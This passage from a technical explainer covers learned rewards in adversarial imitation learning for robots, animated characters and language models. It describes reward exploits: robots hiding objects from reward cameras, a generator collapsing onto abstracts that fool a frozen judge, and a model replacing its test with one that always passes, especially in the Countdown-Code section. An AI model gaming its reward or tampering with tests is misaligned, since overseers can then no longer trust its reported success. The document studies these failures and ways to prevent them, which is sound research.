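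If the discriminator can identify the agent's images by their lighting, the reward can become almost flat. Suppose holding the block adds 1 to the discriminator's raw score. If nothing else differs, holding the block raises D from 0.5 to 0.73, and the reward −log(1 − D) rises by 0.62. But if the lighting lowers all the agent's scores by 5, holding the block raises D only from 0.007 to 0.018, and the reward rises by 0.011.

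Further training can remove an irrelevant cue only if the agent controls it. If the demonstrator always drove with the headlights on, the agent can earn some reward by switching its own on. Once it always does so, the discriminator can no longer use the headlights to tell the agent from the demonstrator and has to use something else. But if the demonstrator always drove in sunshine and the agent practises under cloud, the agent can't remove the difference. Żołna and colleagues note that an image generator has less of this problem because it controls every pixel.

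According to *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023), the policy may also settle in states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour. The paper proposes a penalty that favours features whose connection with the demonstrations would also hold outside the training data.

Żołna and colleagues used 100 human demonstrations for each task and gave the agent one point for every step at which the task was complete, up to 200. GAIL, with some added safeguards, scored about 165 on lifting a red block. With two more blocks on the table, it scored about 30, although the task was the same. Behavioural cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

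The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. To check this, the researchers started the agent's practice runs with block positions copied from the demonstrations, and GAIL did much better. The discriminator also gave 25 new demonstrations a score D below 0.5, while D for its training demonstrations approached 1.

General-purpose regularisers can't reliably solve this. A discriminator needs the red block's position to reward lifting it, and limiting the discriminator's slope doesn't stop it from also using the other two blocks. Spectral normalisation did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks.

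The remedy is to train the discriminator to ignore irrelevant differences. Żołna and colleagues took the first ten images from the demonstrations and from the agent's runs, before either had made much progress on the task, so any differences between the two sets are probably irrelevant. When the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, the method reverses the sign of the loss on them, so the next update makes the discriminator worse at telling them apart. With this change, the agent scored about 180 when the extra blocks were present.

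The method still needed random changes to the images, such as different brightness and cropping. Without them, it scored about 10 with the extra blocks. It also relies on someone choosing images that differ only in irrelevant ways. Using one to 20 early images per run worked well, but performance gradually fell with more, presumably because later images show the task itself.

One safeguard in both methods was to end a practice run early if the discriminator's score stayed above the run's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use success as a cue. It helped on simpler tasks, but the results with the extra blocks show that it isn't enough by itself.

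### Classifiers that robots learn to fool

Instead of a full demonstration, a user can supply pictures of the finished task, such as a mug on a coaster. The programmer trains a classifier to separate these from pictures of the unfinished task, then freezes it and uses the logarithm of its estimated probability of success as the reward. The classifier is reliable only on pictures similar to its training data. As the robot searches for reward, it can produce other kinds of pictures, and it is likely to find some that the classifier wrongly scores as successes.

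*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes agents that earned reward without doing their tasks when the reward came from frozen models that predict a number from an image. A simulated walking robot held a walking pose without moving. An arm that was supposed to lift an object dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. Another arm, which was supposed to stack blocks, hid all of them from the camera. Using the lowest prediction from several reward models helped the walking robot at first, but its performance soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states the robot had found.

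*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps training the classifier. Its method, VICE, uses AIRL's discriminator with examples of successful outcomes in place of full demonstrations. The states the policy visits are the negative examples, so if the policy finds a state that wrongly scores as a success, that state enters the training data as a failure and its score falls.

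The experiment compared VICE with a frozen classifier whose negative examples came from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five training runs, for the version of the method whose objective is success at every step. The last column is for an agent that received a reward of 1 whenever it was actually in the goal region.

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
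|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the frozen classifier on all three tasks, although in the maze the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. On Ant and the pushing task, it also did better than training on the true success signal, probably because its score rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal. The distances don't show how the frozen classifier failed. With that classifier, the Ant started 3 metres from the goal and ended 2.71 metres away, so it may have found a state that the classifier wrongly scored as a success, or it may have had no useful signal to follow.

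Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tested the same idea on a real robot arm. They adapted VICE to reuse old experience and gave it 80 pictures of success per task. They also occasionally asked a person whether a picture from the robot's practice showed success.

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | Classifier with questions | VICE with questions |
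|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

For each question, the robot chose the picture taken since the last question that had the highest estimated probability of success. Singh and colleagues found that asking about the examples where the classifier was least certain, a common choice in active learning, didn't work well. A state that fools the classifier gets a high score rather than an uncertain one, so the highest-scoring pictures are the best place to look for exploits. The robot needed only 25 to 75 answers per task, covering less than half a percent of its steps.

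These success rates come from ten trials per task, so the difference between 60% and 100% is uncertain. But the frozen classifier's 0% on all three tasks is clear evidence against it. VICE with questions was also the most reliable method in simulation, with five training runs per method.

### When success counts as failure

When the policy's own states are used as negative examples, more of them are real successes as the policy improves, but the discriminator is still trained to classify them as failures. It can do this only by finding some other difference from the demonstrations, which brings back the problem of irrelevant cues. The questions in Singh and colleagues' method also help with this, because each confirmed success is added to the positive examples.

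Xu and Denil deal with this by treating the policy's states as unlabelled. Suppose a fraction η of them are successes that look like the demonstrated ones. Then the average loss over all the policy's states is η times the average over successes plus (1 − η) times the average over failures. Rearranging gives

(1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)] = E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_demonstrator[−log(1 − D)].

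Here D is the estimated probability of success. The programmer can compute both averages on the right, and so can train a classifier to tell success from failure without knowing which of the policy's states were failures.

For example, suppose half of the policy's states are successes, and a classifier gives D = 0.9 to every success and 0.1 to every failure. The average of −log(1 − D) over the policy's states is 1.204, nearly all of it from the successes. GAIL's loss would penalise the classifier for all of this. Subtracting half the average over the demonstrators' states, 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.151, leaves only the failures' contribution of 0.053, so the classifier is no longer penalised for recognising that the agent has succeeded.

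A large network can memorise the demonstrations and give them D very close to 1, and the subtraction then makes the estimate of the failure loss negative. A true loss can't be negative, so Xu and Denil stop the estimate from falling below a small negative limit.

In tests, all versions did well on the walking robot. On lifting, the agent trained with the new loss came close to the demonstrator's performance and learned faster than one trained with a heavily regularised GAIL. On stacking, it did much better than GAIL but didn't reach the best possible score. During training on the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator increasingly rejected demonstrations it hadn't trained on, while the discriminator trained with the new loss continued to accept them.

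Somebody has to choose η, although Xu and Denil claim that their method needs no additional assumptions. The right value changes during training, from near 0 for an untrained policy to near 1 for a good one. Xu and Denil kept it at 0.5, as did *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020). If η is too low, the classifier tends to reject everything, and if it is too high, the classifier accepts failures, which the agent can then exploit. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, but Xu and Denil found this by comparing policies trained with different values, and they note that the best value depends on the task and the amount of data.

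The method can also protect a frozen reward model. A second network learns to distinguish the reward model's training states from the states the policy visits, again treating the policy's states as unlabelled. The agent receives the predicted reward only where this network's output indicates that the prediction is reliable, and zero elsewhere. In the lifting example, the reward fell to zero as soon as the gripper moved out of view. The agent then did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

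### A frozen language model as judge

A language model can judge text without any training on the task, and freezing it avoids the instability of training two networks together. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen judge with a co-trained one. The generator, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, received the same instruction every time, which was to write a scientifically plausible research abstract. The reference samples were 5,000 real abstracts from medicine and biomedicine, but the instruction didn't mention the field, so the generator could learn it only from the reward.

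The frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, received one real and one generated abstract in random order and had to pick the real one. The generator earned 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract and 0 otherwise. The co-trained judge, Qwen3-14B, received one abstract at a time, and the reward was its estimated probability that the abstract was real.

With Haiku as judge, the reward rose steadily over 2,000 training steps, but the abstracts became less varied and did not move into biomedicine. At the last step, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, though their wording and invented measurements differed. The paper prints two of them in full, both of which Haiku misclassified as real. They contain many sample sizes and test statistics, which may be why, but Bou and colleagues didn't test this.

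With the co-trained judge, the share of biomedical abstracts approached 100%. Variety fell at first and then returned to about its original level. Bou and colleagues measured variety by converting each abstract to a vector with an embedding model and averaging the distances between pairs of vectors.

The formula for the best discriminator explains why a co-trained judge should resist this kind of collapse. If one reference abstract in a thousand were about oysters and microplastics, and the generator wrote about them 97.7% of the time, the best discriminator would give such an abstract D = 0.001/(0.001 + 0.977), or about 0.001, and the generator would do better by writing about something else. Haiku's verdict, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many similar abstracts the generator has already produced, so once the generator finds a topic that reliably wins, nothing in that reward favours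 a second topic. Both generators also had a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but it didn't prevent the collapse.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the judges differed in other ways:

- Haiku had never trained on the reference abstracts and worked from a prompt, while Qwen3-14B learned from them throughout.
- Haiku compared two abstracts, while Qwen3-14B scored one.
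- Haiku's reward was 0 or 1, while Qwen3-14B's could take any value in between.
- Only Haiku had a real abstract for comparison and a sentence in its prompt saying that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

The domain hint and the real abstract should have made Haiku's job easier, so they strengthen the case against it. The binary reward may have put Haiku at a disadvantage, because the training algorithm compares each abstract's reward with the average for a group of eight, and if all eight fool Haiku, the group provides no signal for further improvement. A fairer test would train Qwen3-14B for a while, freeze a copy, and then continue training one generator against the frozen copy and another against a judge that keeps learning. The experiment is strong evidence that a prompted judge can fail badly under optimisation, but weaker evidence that freezing was the cause.

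To measure success, Haiku 4.5 decided which abstracts counted as biomedical, using a prompt that explicitly excluded environmental toxicology. The oyster abstracts failed under that rule, which the judge's prompt did not state. Even so, 125 abstracts on one narrow topic is a clear failure.

### What co-training can and cannot repair

An ideal discriminator that observes everything relevant assigns D below 0.5 to any behaviour more common in the policy's runs than in the demonstrations, so an agent that keeps repeating an exploit loses reward for it. Bou and colleagues saw signs of this in the abstract experiment, where the generator's reward and the judge's accuracy rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. The generator probably found outputs that the judge misclassified, the judge learned to recognise them, and the generator had to change again.

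The correction comes only after the policy has used the exploit. In a simulator, this delay wastes some computing time, but a real robot may already have broken something. In a later experiment, Bou and colleagues also replayed old outputs to the judge so that it would keep detecting past exploits.

The discriminator must also be able to detect the exploit. Suppose a robot drops an object outside the camera's view, but the demonstrator's gripper often leaves the view too, while still holding the object. The images are the same in both cases, so the discriminator has to give them the same D, however long it trains. It would need another camera or a sensor in the gripper to tell them apart. Even when the input does show a difference, a discriminator that is less capable than the agent may miss it. Regularisers that blur the discriminator's input to keep training stable can have the same effect.

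Some faults occur even when the discriminator isn't frozen. In the example with the start, the middle and the goal, the discriminator was optimal after every round of retraining, but the agent still earned more by circling because the final state was missing. The discriminators that memorised block positions were also co-trained, and further training made them rely more on irrelevant cues.

A learned reward is frozen again when someone reuses it. AIRL's state-only reward is meant for training new policies after a change such as a moved wall or a robot losing the use of its front legs. The new policy can reach states that neither the demonstrator nor the old policy visited, where the reward has never been corrected. AIRL's success with the damaged Ant shows that such a reward can still work after a large change, but it doesn't rule out exploits in other environments or with longer optimisation.

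Continuing to train the discriminator in the new setting doesn't easily solve the problem, because the demonstrations still come from the old one. The discriminator may be able to identify the agent's runs from the wall's position alone. Xu and Denil tested a mild version of this by changing the shapes of irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the agent's practice, and their loss performed better than GAIL's. Their loss would probably help less with the damaged Ant, which can't move like the Ant in the demonstrations however well it does the task. A person could instead provide examples of success from the new setting by labeling some of the new agent's highest-scoring states, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

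## What does a learned reward add when part of the objective can be written down?

Many objectives have one part that is easy to score and another that isn't. A clock measures a kart's lap time, but nobody has a formula for smooth driving. A test suite can check whether a program works, but not whether a colleague would accept the code. A programmer can write a reward for the measurable part and train a discriminator on demonstrations to score the rest. The demonstrations then only have to show the desired style, so the agent can learn tasks that no demonstrator performed.

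### Motion style for simulated characters

In computer animation, a character in a physics simulation may have to reach a place or hit a target, and should look natural while doing so. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, trained such characters on a weighted sum:

r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style.

The character's reward combines a task reward and a style reward, each with a weight of 0.5. The task reward is a simple formula, such as one that measures how closely the character keeps to a target speed and direction. The style reward comes from a discriminator, called an *adversarial motion prior*, that compares the character's movements with motion recordings.

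Motion recordings contain poses but not the commands that produced them, so the discriminator receives two consecutive states instead of a state and an action. Its input includes the movement of the pelvis, the angles and velocities of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. It doesn't include the task, so the same recordings can be used for walking to a target or dribbling a ball. When joint velocities were left out of the input, a character that should have learned to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

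The discriminator uses a least-squares loss. It outputs a score d without a sigmoid, and training minimises the average of (d − 1)² over the recordings plus the average of (d + 1)² over the character's own motion. The style reward is

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²).

If a transition has density p in the recordings and q in the character's motion, the best score is d = (p − q)/(p + q), which is 2D − 1 for the usual D = p/(p + q). The style reward is then 1 − (1 − D)², or 0.75 when the motion matches the recordings. It lies between 0 and 1, so it can't dominate the task reward. The squared loss also penalises scores that overshoot their targets, which makes a flat reward less likely. Training still needed a gradient penalty, because performance fluctuated widely without one.

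Adding the task and style rewards lets the agent trade style against the task. Suppose half the recordings show walking and half show running, and the task always calls for running. If the character always runs, the ideal discriminator gives running D = 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 and a style reward of 0.56. Walking, which the character never does, has D = 1 and a style reward of 1. With equal weights, the character keeps running all the time only if running earns at least 0.44 more task reward per step than walking. If running earns only 0.2 more, the two gaits earn the same total when the character runs 70% of the time. The discriminator therefore penalises the character for using natural gaits in different proportions from the recordings.

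The recordings limited what the characters could do. In one task, a humanoid had to move in a given direction at a target speed. The task return ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged over three trained policies.

| Recordings | Target speed | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 1–5 m/s | 0.90 |
| Running only | 1–5 m/s | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 1–5 m/s | 0.46 |
| One clip of a zombie walk | 1 m/s | 0.94 |

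With the mixed recordings, the character walked at low speeds and ran at high ones, although nobody had labelled the clips or told it which to use. With only walking clips, it never ran, and it missed the higher target speeds. In another task, the character learned to walk up to a target and punch it from clips that showed either walking or punching but never both. Peng and colleagues report that, across tasks, training with recordings achieved returns comparable to training without them and produced much more lifelike movement.

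For following a single clip, the discriminator was less precise than a hand-written reward, which gave a lower average pose error in 18 of 20 tests. In the front flip, the character tended to shuffle forwards without flipping, which avoided a fall. As on Hopper, the reward was never negative, so the character received reward just for staying upright. With large collections of clips, the policy also tended to copy only a few of the recorded behaviours.

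*AMP* left open how different parts of the body could perform different skills at once. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023) uses a separate discriminator for each group of body parts, so the legs can follow one set of recordings and the arms another. It treats balancing the discriminators' rewards as a multi-objective problem.

### A robot that jumps through a gate

Robotics researchers adopted motion priors partly to avoid designing complex rewards. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a robot trained to track a recorded motion closely has too little freedom to do anything else, while a discriminator lets it depart from the recording when the task requires.

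In *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same style reward to train a 22-kilogram four-legged robot to jump through a square gate not much bigger than its body. They first trained a policy to follow speed and turning commands in the style of recorded animals. They then froze that policy and trained a second one to choose commands that would take the robot through the gate.

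The first policy's reward weighted the task at 0.8, style at 0.2 and smoothness penalties at 0.5. Perfect tracking of the commands earned 1.2 per step, not counting a bonus for lifting the feet during a jump, while perfect style earned 0.2. Style therefore had much less influence than in *AMP*. Even with the discriminator, the researchers still had to design part of the reward, writing three task terms and three penalties and choosing a weight for each.

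They also had to choose the recordings carefully. They sampled jumps six times as heavily as slow movements, and they left out trotting because the policy extended the trot to high speeds so easily that it didn't learn to jump. The finished policy mostly paced at commanded speeds below about 1.5 metres per second and made running jumps above that.

The real robot reached 2.5 metres per second and stayed in the air for about 0.44 seconds. The researchers moved the gate sideways through eight positions spanning 2.8 metres and report no failures. The robot found the gate with its onboard camera but got its own position from a motion-capture system in the room.

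It is harder to tell how much the style reward contributed, because the successful system also had two levels of control and was not compared with a two-level system without the style reward. A single policy trained in simulation without the style reward earned a high task reward, but it moved jerkily and collided more often. Adding the style reward to this single policy made training unstable and reduced performance. These results suggest that the discriminator worked best when it had to shape only basic movement and another policy handled the difficult task.

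### Correct answers that look human

For language models, the measurable part is often correctness. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model a reward of 1 if a verifier accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. This reward does not measure how the model reaches a correct result. For example, a model that should fix one faulty line can pass every test by rewriting the whole program.

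Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a discriminator trained on demonstrations. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two signals:

r = V · D,

where V is the verifier's 0 or 1 and D is the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The generator learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

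The discriminator starts as a copy of the same language model with a classifier on top. Of the generated answers, it trains only on those that pass the verifier, because it doesn't affect the reward for the others. This also stops it from relying on obvious errors to recognise generated answers. For stability, VARL uses an accuracy gate and replays earlier answers.

The programmer also chooses what the discriminator receives. For bug fixes, it gets the program without the model's reasoning. For stories, it gets another language model's summary of the plot, style and tone. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, which swung up and down during training.

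In a bug-fixing experiment on 500 faulty programs, with human programmers' fixes as demonstrations, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the verifier alone. Its edits were close in size to the human ones, while the verifier-only model made much larger changes despite an instruction not to rewrite the program. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

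The story experiment had no mechanical verifier. V was 1 if a frozen language model preferred the generated story to a human one, so this half of the reward could be exploited too. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the frozen model's preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the stories it produced had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% of the stories from this method were overwritten, a fault almost absent with the other methods. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the range of human writing. GPT-5.5 also labelled the tone and style, so both the win rates and the style comparisons depend on one model's judgement.

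### Tampering with the tests

A discriminator can also compensate for a faulty verifier. In Countdown-Code, a model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with 54/2 + 29. The model returns one file with the solution and another with the test that checks it. It is told to leave the test unchanged, but the training reward comes from running whatever test it returns, so it can earn full reward by replacing the test with one that always passes. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with a protected copy of the test.

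The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them tampered with the test. Every reinforcement learning run started from a model trained to copy these demonstrations. Training on the faulty verifier alone soon produced a model that edited the test instead of doing the arithmetic. Even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, tampering stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tested. The penalty compares the models token by token, and a tampered answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one.

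With VARL, tampering rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the protected test was the reward. The formula for the best discriminator explains why tampering fell. If every passing answer from the generator tampers, but only 10% of the demonstrations do, a tampered answer gets D = 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09. An honest answer, which the generator never produces, gets D close to 1.

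The same formula doesn't predict that tampering will almost disappear. Suppose honest attempts pass 60% of the time and tampering always passes. With an ideal discriminator, the two strategies earn the same average reward when the model tampers in about 14% of its answers, but the observed rate is 1%. One possible reason is that VARL replays old answers, drawing half of them from the whole history of training. These would include many tampered answers from the early peak, so the discriminator would keep scoring tampering low after the generator had mostly stopped.

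The experiment shows that a discriminator can suppress tampering that a model has already learned, even when some demonstrations contain it. However, the discriminator received the edited test file, so it could see the tampering directly. The experiment also doesn't show how often models tamper when they haven't first been trained on cheating examples. Bou and colleagues used the same task without that training and saw little tampering.

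### Scoring the steps of a solution

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives every step of a long solution the same reward, even the wrong steps. *AIRL-S* uses a discriminator to score each step, so its learned reward adds detail about correctness rather than a separate standard of style.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, treat the question and the steps so far as the state and the next step as the action. They use AIRL's discriminator, and its reward log D − log(1 − D). The demonstrations are the model's own solutions that reached the correct answer, so nobody has to mark individual steps. The policy maximises

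λ · J_steps + (1 − λ) · J_outcome,

where J_steps is the objective for the discriminator's rewards and J_outcome is the GRPO objective for the final answer. They set λ to 0.5, which did better overall than either objective alone.

Because the demonstrations are a filtered sample of the model's own output, the ideal step reward measures how much a step changes the model's chance of success. Suppose the model solves a question in 25% of all attempts, but in 50% of those that begin with a certain opening. That opening is then twice as common among correct solutions as among all solutions, so its reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69. An opening that lowers the chance of success to 5% gets log 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The discriminator is in effect learning to predict success from a partial solution. This relationship is exact only if the correct solutions come from the current policy, and *AIRL-S* also keeps older ones.

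The method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks from 48.9% to 57.5%. Jin and colleagues point out that this matches GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored 57.0%. Training on final answers alone, the more informative comparison, gave lower training and validation accuracy.

They then reused the step scorer to choose among several solutions to each question, which raised the model's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.3%. The scorer also helped other models choose among their solutions. Averaged over four models, it beat two existing scorers by 2.4 and 1.4 percentage points. These margins are small, given that one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Even so, a scorer trained without step labels did at least as well as one trained with them. Choosing among a fixed set of solutions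 also exploits a frozen scorer's errors less than training against it does, because the generator does not adapt to them.

### Adding or multiplying

*AMP* and *AIRL-S* add the learned reward to the written one, while VARL multiplies the two. For example, a correct answer might have a style score of 0.3 and a failed one a style score of 0.9.

| Rule | Correct, style 0.3 | Failed, style 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
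| Sum, success worth 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Sum, success worth 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.3 | 0 |

If the two rewards are added, the failed answer scores higher whenever success is worth less than 0.6, so somebody has to choose how much weight to give success. Multiplying them gives any failed answer zero reward, whatever its style.

Damani and colleagues compared adding the verifier's reward to the discriminator's score D with multiplying the two, with success worth 1. In bug fixing the results were similar, since a smaller edit raises the style score under either rule. In Countdown-Code, addition did much worse. Suppose the model solves 20% of the problems honestly, tampering always passes the verifier, and D is 0.5 for honest answers and 0.05 for tampered ones. Under addition, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for an honest attempt and 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 for tampering. Under multiplication,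 it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for an honest attempt and 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 for tampering. With multiplication, a low D keeps the reward low even when the verifier wrongly accepts an answer.

The product gives every failed answer zero reward, so the model can't learn which failures were better. If the model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, a group of eight answers contains no success 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. A sum would still guide the model by giving more reward to failed answers that look more like demonstrations. This matters for a character learning to walk, which may need a natural gait before it can reach any target. The product also gives zero to a good answer that the verifier wrongly rejects, however high its learned reward.

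A discriminator that becomes too strong does more damage when its score is multiplied by the correctness reward than when the two are added. If it recognises every generated answer and gives it D = 0.01, a correct answer earns only 0.01 more than a wrong one under multiplication, compared with 1 more under addition. VARL's accuracy gate is therefore more important than it would be with a sum.

The choice of reward function is also narrower. AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) would give a correct answer with D = 0.3 a reward of −0.85, which is lower than the zero a wrong answer receives. Damani and colleagues use D itself because it stays between 0 and 1.

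Bou and colleagues compared a verifier alone with a verifier multiplied by a co-trained judge, which provides an independent check on whether multiplication harms accuracy.

| Task | Verifier alone | Judge × verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Countdown-Code | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| Deriving a molecule's formula | 67.9% | 77.6% |

The differences on the first two tasks are within the margin of error. The gain on the third is larger than the margin, though its cause is unclear. The judge can rank the answers in a group when all are correct, but it adds nothing when all are wrong.

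Damani and colleagues say the product makes correctness the primary objective. This is true for any single answer, but not for a policy that must choose an approach before it knows whether that approach will work. The average reward under VARL is the pass rate times the average D of the answers that pass. Suppose rewriting a program passes the tests 90% of the time with D = 0.3, and a small patch passes 50% of the time with D = 0.6. The rewrite earns 0.27 on average and the patch earns 0.30, so the policy learns to prefer the approach that fails more often. VARL's bug-fixing accuracy shows no sign of this loss, but the rule does not prevent it.

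A reward of V · (1 + D) would avoid it, since the rewrite would earn 1.17 and the patch 0.80. But in the Countdown-Code example, tampering would earn 1.05 and an honest attempt only 0.30. The product resists tampering because a low D can outweigh a high pass rate, and for the same reason it can reward style over real accuracy. A programmer who trusts the verifier should therefore limit how much the discriminator can lower the reward for a correct answer. If the model can fool the verifier, the product is safer.

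## Can it train language models where no verifier exists?

VARL and AIRL-S both need a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Nobody can write such a program for a poem or a research proposal, although good examples of both are easy to collect. On tasks like these, the discriminator has to supply the whole reward. Early attempts to train text generators this way did poorly. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do much better, but some use supervision beyond the examples.

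### Earlier text generators

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An image generator can adjust its pixels slightly to raise the discriminator's score, but there is no way to adjust a token slightly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) therefore used reinforcement learning. Each token was an action, and the reward was the discriminator's score for the finished sentence. To score an unfinished sentence, the method completed it several times and averaged the scores.

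In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia and colleagues found that language GANs did worse than ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which is behavioural cloning for text. Earlier comparisons had mostly measured sample quality, which a generator can improve by writing less varied text. Any language model can make the same trade by lowering its sampling *temperature* T. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so T = 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. When the paper compared both kinds of model over a range of temperatures, the likelihood-trained ones wrote better text at every level of variety.

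*TextGAIL* (2021) applied GAIL to pretrained language models, which already write fluently. Bou and colleagues point out that TextGAIL also trains the generator directly on the demonstrations. Doing this with a model that reasons before it answers would require demonstrations of the reasoning as well as the answers.

### Copying a stronger model

Companies that sell access to a language model often return only its text, not the probabilities behind it. People who want a smaller model, the *student*, to behave like this *teacher* usually train it to copy the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a discriminator. The method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), needs a set of prompts and the teacher's answer to each.

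The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that gives an answer a score s. For each prompt, it trains on the loss

−log σ(s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer)),

where σ is the sigmoid. The loss is 0.31 if the teacher's answer scores 1 higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the student's answer scores 1 higher. The student's reward is the score of its own answer, and it learns by GRPO.

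This reward is closely related to AIRL's. Suppose the discriminator receives two answers, a and b, one from each model. If the teacher writes an answer with probability p and the student with probability q, the odds that a is the teacher's are p(a)q(b) to p(b)q(a). The loss is lowest when s(a) − s(b) is the logarithm of these odds, so the ideal score is log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt. GRPO removes the constant by subtracting the group's average reward, which leaves AIRL's reward. Maximising this reward minimises the reverse KL divergence. In a toy test where the student was too simple to match the teacher, the GAD student concentrated on part of the teacher's distribution, as expected when minimising reverse KL, while the clone spread over all of it.

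In the main experiments, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and the five students had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. The table gives the results for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Model | Score, chat prompts | Score, average of three other sets | Tokens per chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 49.5 | 322 |
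| Cloning | 50.6 | 49.1 | 319 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 51.0 | 439 |
| Teacher | 51.7 | 49.8 | 329 |

GAD beat cloning for every student on every set of prompts. But the teacher and the untrained student score almost the same, so a score near the teacher's is weak evidence that a student matches the teacher. The GAD student's answers were also a third longer than the teacher's, which may have raised its scores, since language models that grade text often favour longer answers. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to choose which version of each student to report. Their human comparisons are more convincing. In almost all of them, people preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

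They also compared a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one. Both had the same design and training data, so the comparison isolated the effect of freezing better than the experiment with Haiku did. When the student trained against the frozen discriminator, its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. With the co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

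GAD worked well only when both networks were trained before the adversarial game began. The student spent one pass through the data cloning the teacher, while the discriminator learned to tell their responses apart. Without the discriminator's early training, a seven-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the chat prompts, compared with 50.8 for the full method and 49.2 for cloning.

### Learning to reason from finished answers

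Cloning is a poor way to teach reasoning if the demonstrations contain only answers. A reasoning model writes a trace z before its answer a to a question q, so its probability of giving that answer is a sum over every possible trace:

π(a|q) = Σ_z π(a, z|q).

There are far too many traces to add up, so reinforcement learning instead samples a trace and an answer, and rewards the trace according to how good the answer is.

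*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains language models without a verifier, using only questions and expert answers. In its method, RARO, one language model plays both the policy and the critic, the paper's name for the discriminator. The critic receives a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. It earns 1 for picking correctly and a smaller amount, such as 0.55, for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, and perhaps 0.6 for a tie.

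The critic earns 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it does best to declare one whenever its choice would be right less than 55% of the time. A policy that matches the expert then reliably earns 0.6. If the critic had to choose between two equally good answers, the policy's reward would depend on a random guess.

Cai and colleagues derive a simpler version, in which the critic scores one answer at a time, from the maximum-likelihood objective. For a reward r, the best policy under a penalty of weight β for drifting from a reference model π_ref is

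π(a|q) ∝ π_ref(a|q) · exp(r(a, q)/β).

This is the maximum entropy model with the reference model's probabilities as a starting point. The derivative of the demonstrations' log-likelihood with respect to the reward's weights is then (E_expert[∇r] − E_policy[∇r])/β, so training raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's answers. The derivation doesn't cover the pairwise verdicts with ties that RARO uses, so the evidence for those comes from the experiments.

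In the first task, a version of Countdown, the model had to make 24 from four numbers. The second, DeepMath, is a collection of general mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

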